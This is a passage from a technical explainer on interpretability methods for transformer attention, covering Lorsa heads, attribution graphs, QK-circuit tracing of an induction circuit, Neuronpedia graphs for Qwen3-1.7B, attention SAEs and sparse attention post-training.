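$$\text{original: } \sum_m A^m_{ij}\, W_{OV}^m \qquad\qquad \text{Lorsa: } \sum_{h \in S_i} A^h_{ij}\, w_o^h w_v^{h\top} .$$

The cosine similarity between Lorsa's matrix and the original's cannot reach 1 in general, because Lorsa's has a rank of at most 64 in Pythia and the original's can be much higher. A fair upper limit would be the similarity between the original and the best matrix of rank 64. A researcher could also calculate the similarity separately for Lorsa heads that match original heads and for those that don't.

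Even a perfect match with an original head would not show that Lorsa's particular pieces are real units, because a head with 64 dimensions can be cut into rank-one pieces in many ways. A neuron feature, by contrast, matches a specific direction that the model uses. Training two Lorsa layers with different random seeds would show whether Lorsa finds the same pieces each time. The seeds would also assign heads to QK groups differently. If the "you" head reappeared with the same directions and z patterns but with different heads in its group, that would be good evidence that its function does not depend on which heads it shares a circuit with.

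Luger and colleagues suggest starting with heads whose jobs researchers already know, and trying methods like Lorsa on a few early-layer heads that are easy to understand. They would also like to see the head for years, long words and line breaks split into three heads that together reproduce its output. Lorsa would probably split this head into more than three, since each job may need several output directions. It would be important to check whether any of the resulting heads mixes the three jobs, for example by responding to both "776" after "1" and "ability" after "interpret".

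## Using the layer to trace a circuit

A circuit is the chain of components through which a model reaches a particular answer. Researchers already trace circuits with transcoders alone, so the question is what Lorsa's heads add.

### The usual graph

The standard tool is the attribution graph from *Circuit Tracing*. Its main nodes are input tokens, active transcoder features and output logits, and each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still describes the method as replacing the MLP layers and keeping the model's own attention.

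*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how to build the graph. Researchers run a prompt with transcoders in place of the MLP layers and add the transcoders' errors back in, so that the output for that prompt exactly matches the original model's. They then hold the attention patterns, and the numbers that the normalisation layers divide by, at their recorded values. This makes everything between one feature and the next linear, so a single backward pass from a node gives all the edges into it. Repeating this for every node produces the graph.

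The graph doesn't show why a head attended where it did, because the attention patterns are treated as constants. It also doesn't show which heads carried the information, because each edge sums the paths through every head.

Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, and the model predicts "Potter" next. The graph can trace this prediction back to the first "Potter", but it may omit the first "Harry", because that token affects the prediction mainly through the induction head's keys.

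### A two-layer model with both parts replaced

He and colleagues first tried to fill this gap in a two-layer transformer. They trained Lorsa layers for its attention and transcoders for its MLPs, then traced its behaviour by alternating between two kinds of step.

The first kind of step holds the attention patterns fixed and traces outputs backwards, from a logit to the heads and features that raised it, or from a head to whatever supplied its values. The second kind explains an attention pattern. It pairs features at the query token with features at the key token, multiplies each pair through the QK circuit, and ranks the pairs by how much they add to the attention score. The features in the top pairs are then starting points for more steps of the first kind.

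For the Harry Potter text, the trace would go like this:

1. The logit of "Potter" at the second "Harry" leads back to a Lorsa head in the second layer.
2. That head's activation comes from the first "Potter", where $w_v$ reads which token it is.
3. The head attends there mainly because of one pair of features: "the current token is Harry" on the query side and "the previous token is Harry" on the key side.
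4. The key-side feature leads back to a Lorsa head in the first layer, which copied it from the first "Harry".

Only step 3 looks inside the QK circuit. A trace without it would end at the first "Potter" and never reach step 4.

He et al. obtained a clear graph of induction this way, the only circuit the preprint reports. This is a useful check on the procedure because Elhage et al. had already worked out the same circuit from the original heads of a two-layer model. He et al. found no richer behaviour and no graph that involved transcoder features, which they attribute to the small model's limited abilities. The experiment therefore didn't test the main reason for replacing both kinds of layer, which is to follow a computation that passes back and forth between attention and MLPs. He et al. write in the abstract of the ICLR version that the attempt revealed "clean global circuits", which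 sounds more confident than this result justifies.

### The search for heads that feed other heads

In step 4, one head writes something that another head uses in its keys. Researchers call this K-composition, or Q-composition if the second head uses it in its queries. Because Lorsa heads are finer-grained than original heads, He and colleagues expected to find many more such pairs. But their early attempts to find them failed, except for the induction circuit in the two-layer model.

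The layer's design may be part of the reason. An original head that copies the previous token can pass on the identity of thousands of tokens, so its connection to an induction head appears as one strong link. Each Lorsa head writes in only one direction, so it takes many heads to pass on the same information, and each of their links is weaker.

Weak links are hard to distinguish from chance because the QK circuits are wide. In Pythia-160M, a random direction has on average a twelfth of its squared length in the 64 dimensions that a key matrix reads, so nearly every earlier head seems to feed nearly every later circuit a little. A full search would cover about 39 million pairs of an earlier Lorsa head and a later QK circuit, and a real match would identify only a group of 64 heads. He and colleagues consider narrower, independent QK circuits crucial for circuit tracing.

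Tracing a single prompt avoids most of this search, because only the heads active on that prompt can matter.

### Attention nodes in Qwen3-1.7B

The OpenMOSS team traced circuits on single prompts in a larger model. *Bridging the Attention Gap* introduced "complete replacement models", which combine Lorsa layers with transcoders so that both attention and MLPs have sparse replacements. The release notes of *Llamascopium*, OpenMOSS's software library for training Lorsa layers, date this introduction to 12 February 2026. On 21 April, Lin and colleagues announced that Neuronpedia could generate the circuit graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

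In these graphs, a circle is a transcoder feature and a triangle is a Lorsa head. If the attention pattern is fixed, an edge into a triangle is a piece of the head's z pattern. Suppose an earlier node $u$ adds the vector $r_{u,j}$ to the head's input at token $j$. Its direct effect on the head's activation at token $i$ is

$$A_{ij}\,(w_v \cdot r_{u,j}) .$$

If the head's attention weight on token $j$ is 0.7 and a single transcoder feature contributes 2.5 to the value the head reads there, the edge from that feature has a strength of $0.7 \times 2.5 = 1.75$.

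When a user selects a triangle, Neuronpedia opens the head's page of examples and lists the main contributors to its attention in a panel called Node Connections. One list ranks individual features on the query side and the key side (marginal contributors), and another ranks pairs. The pairs are there because an attention score is a sum over them:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} r_{a,i}^\top\, W_{QK}\, r_{b,j},$$

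where $a$ runs over everything that contributes to the input at the query token and $b$ over everything that contributes at the key token. (This treats the scaling of queries and keys as constant and includes the rotation for their distance in $W_{QK}$.) A feature's marginal contribution is the sum of all the terms it appears in. For the second "Harry" attending to the first "Potter", the terms might be:

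| | Key: previous token is "Harry" | Key: token is a surname | Query feature's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query: current token is "Harry" | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Query: text is fiction | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Key feature's total | 4.2 | 0.8 | 5.0 |

The 4.0 shows that two of the features match each other. The totals show which features matter, but they can't distinguish a match from two separate preferences. For example, four terms of 1 each give the same totals as two matched pairs with terms of 2 each and zeros elsewhere.

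Even a large contribution may have no effect on where the head attends, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. If the text also mentions a "Smith", the surname terms add 0.8 to that token's score, as they do for "Potter". "Potter" still scores 4.2 higher, entirely because of the feature for the previous token, and so gets about 67 times as much attention. It therefore helps to compare the contributors at the token a head attended to with those at tokens it could have attended to instead.

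Two triangles from the same QK group have the same contributors for the same pair of tokens, so any difference in their activations comes from what the heads read.

The node labels also need checking. A head in the last layer is labeled *say "lp"*, but Neuronpedia lists the label's source as unknown and shows no score for it.

Lin and colleagues' example is the "Dallas Austin graph", in which the model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A usual graph can connect features for Texas at "Dallas" to the answer at the end of the prompt. Attention nodes could also show which layer moved this information, and whether the head attended to "Dallas" because the question was about a state or only because Dallas is a place. These two explanations would lead to different predictions for a prompt that mentions a second city.

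This detail makes the graph larger. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers with 64 active Lorsa heads per token, so a ten-token prompt has about 18,000 active heads before pruning. The detail also adds a source of error, because a Lorsa layer only approximates the original attention output. The usual graph's attention is exact on the prompt because it uses the original heads' patterns and OV circuits. Anyone who relies on a chain of triangles should check how much of the original attention output its heads account for, and whether removing an important key-side feature from the original model changes the original attention layer's output as the graph predicts.

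### Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs

One can get attention nodes with less compute by training SAEs on the outputs of the attention layers. Jermyn and colleagues combined such SAEs with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers. The resulting graphs show the layer and token at which attention moved information, and include a feature to inspect at each such step. In a usual graph, these steps are hidden inside the edges.

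They found the graphs moderately useful, but less so than they had expected. The attention features often resembled transcoder features already in the graph, or were easy to guess from them. Lorsa could have the same problem, because its heads also write single directions, which may duplicate nearby transcoder features and add nodes to the graph without adding information.

SAE features also can't explain attention patterns. To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to attend to one of the options, and Jermyn and colleagues point out that all the interesting logic is in that choice. The original heads that contribute to a feature also change from prompt to prompt. SAE features show researchers only where information arrives, while multitoken transcoders also show where it was active before it moved.

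In return, SAEs are easier to train. They suit a first pass over many prompts to find what moved and in which layer. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* uses the same two components and lets each feature depend on only a few earlier ones, which should make the graphs easier to follow.

Attention patterns can also be explained without Lorsa. On the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers describe QK attributions, which explain the original heads' attention scores in terms of features at the query and key tokens. The method also calculates how much each head contributes to an edge. They consider it a significant qualitative improvement on their earlier graphs, and used it to confirm some hypotheses that they previously had no way to validate. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces ACC++, which identifies the low-dimensional signals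 that cause a head to attend from one token to another. It needs only one forward pass and no replacement model.

Both methods explain the patterns that the original heads produced, so they avoid the risk that a replacement layer's attention patterns have different causes. Lorsa may have an advantage when several heads do one job together, because a single Lorsa head could then replace several partial explanations. Researchers could test this by tracing the same prompts with Lorsa and with QK attributions, then comparing how well readers of each graph predict the effect of changing the prompt.

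### Training the model to attend sparsely

Another option is to change the model so that its own attention is easier to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) continues training GPT-2 to make its attention patterns sparse, then builds graphs with cross-layer transcoders.

To measure the benefit, the study splits each edge of a graph into the contributions of individual heads and of individual key-query pairs, then counts how many of each are needed to account for 90% of the edge. On average, the sparse model needs 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs than the original GPT-2 and 3.4 times fewer heads, so most of the reduction comes from each head using roughly five times fewer pairs. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", the graph involves five heads, compared with more than forty in the original. This is at least an eightfold reduction, so the example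 is probably more favourable than most.

So few pairs remain that explaining each one is practical. For a given pair, the study calculates how every other feature in the graph affects the query and the key. Attention-output SAEs do not provide this kind of explanation.

But these explanations are about the new model. The original GPT-2 may have used its forty heads differently, even if both models answer "small". Sparse post-training is therefore a poor choice for investigating why an existing model gave a particular answer, since it changes the model's weights, while Lorsa and QK attributions do not. It makes more sense for a developer who can still choose to release the sparse version, because the graphs would then describe the model that people use.
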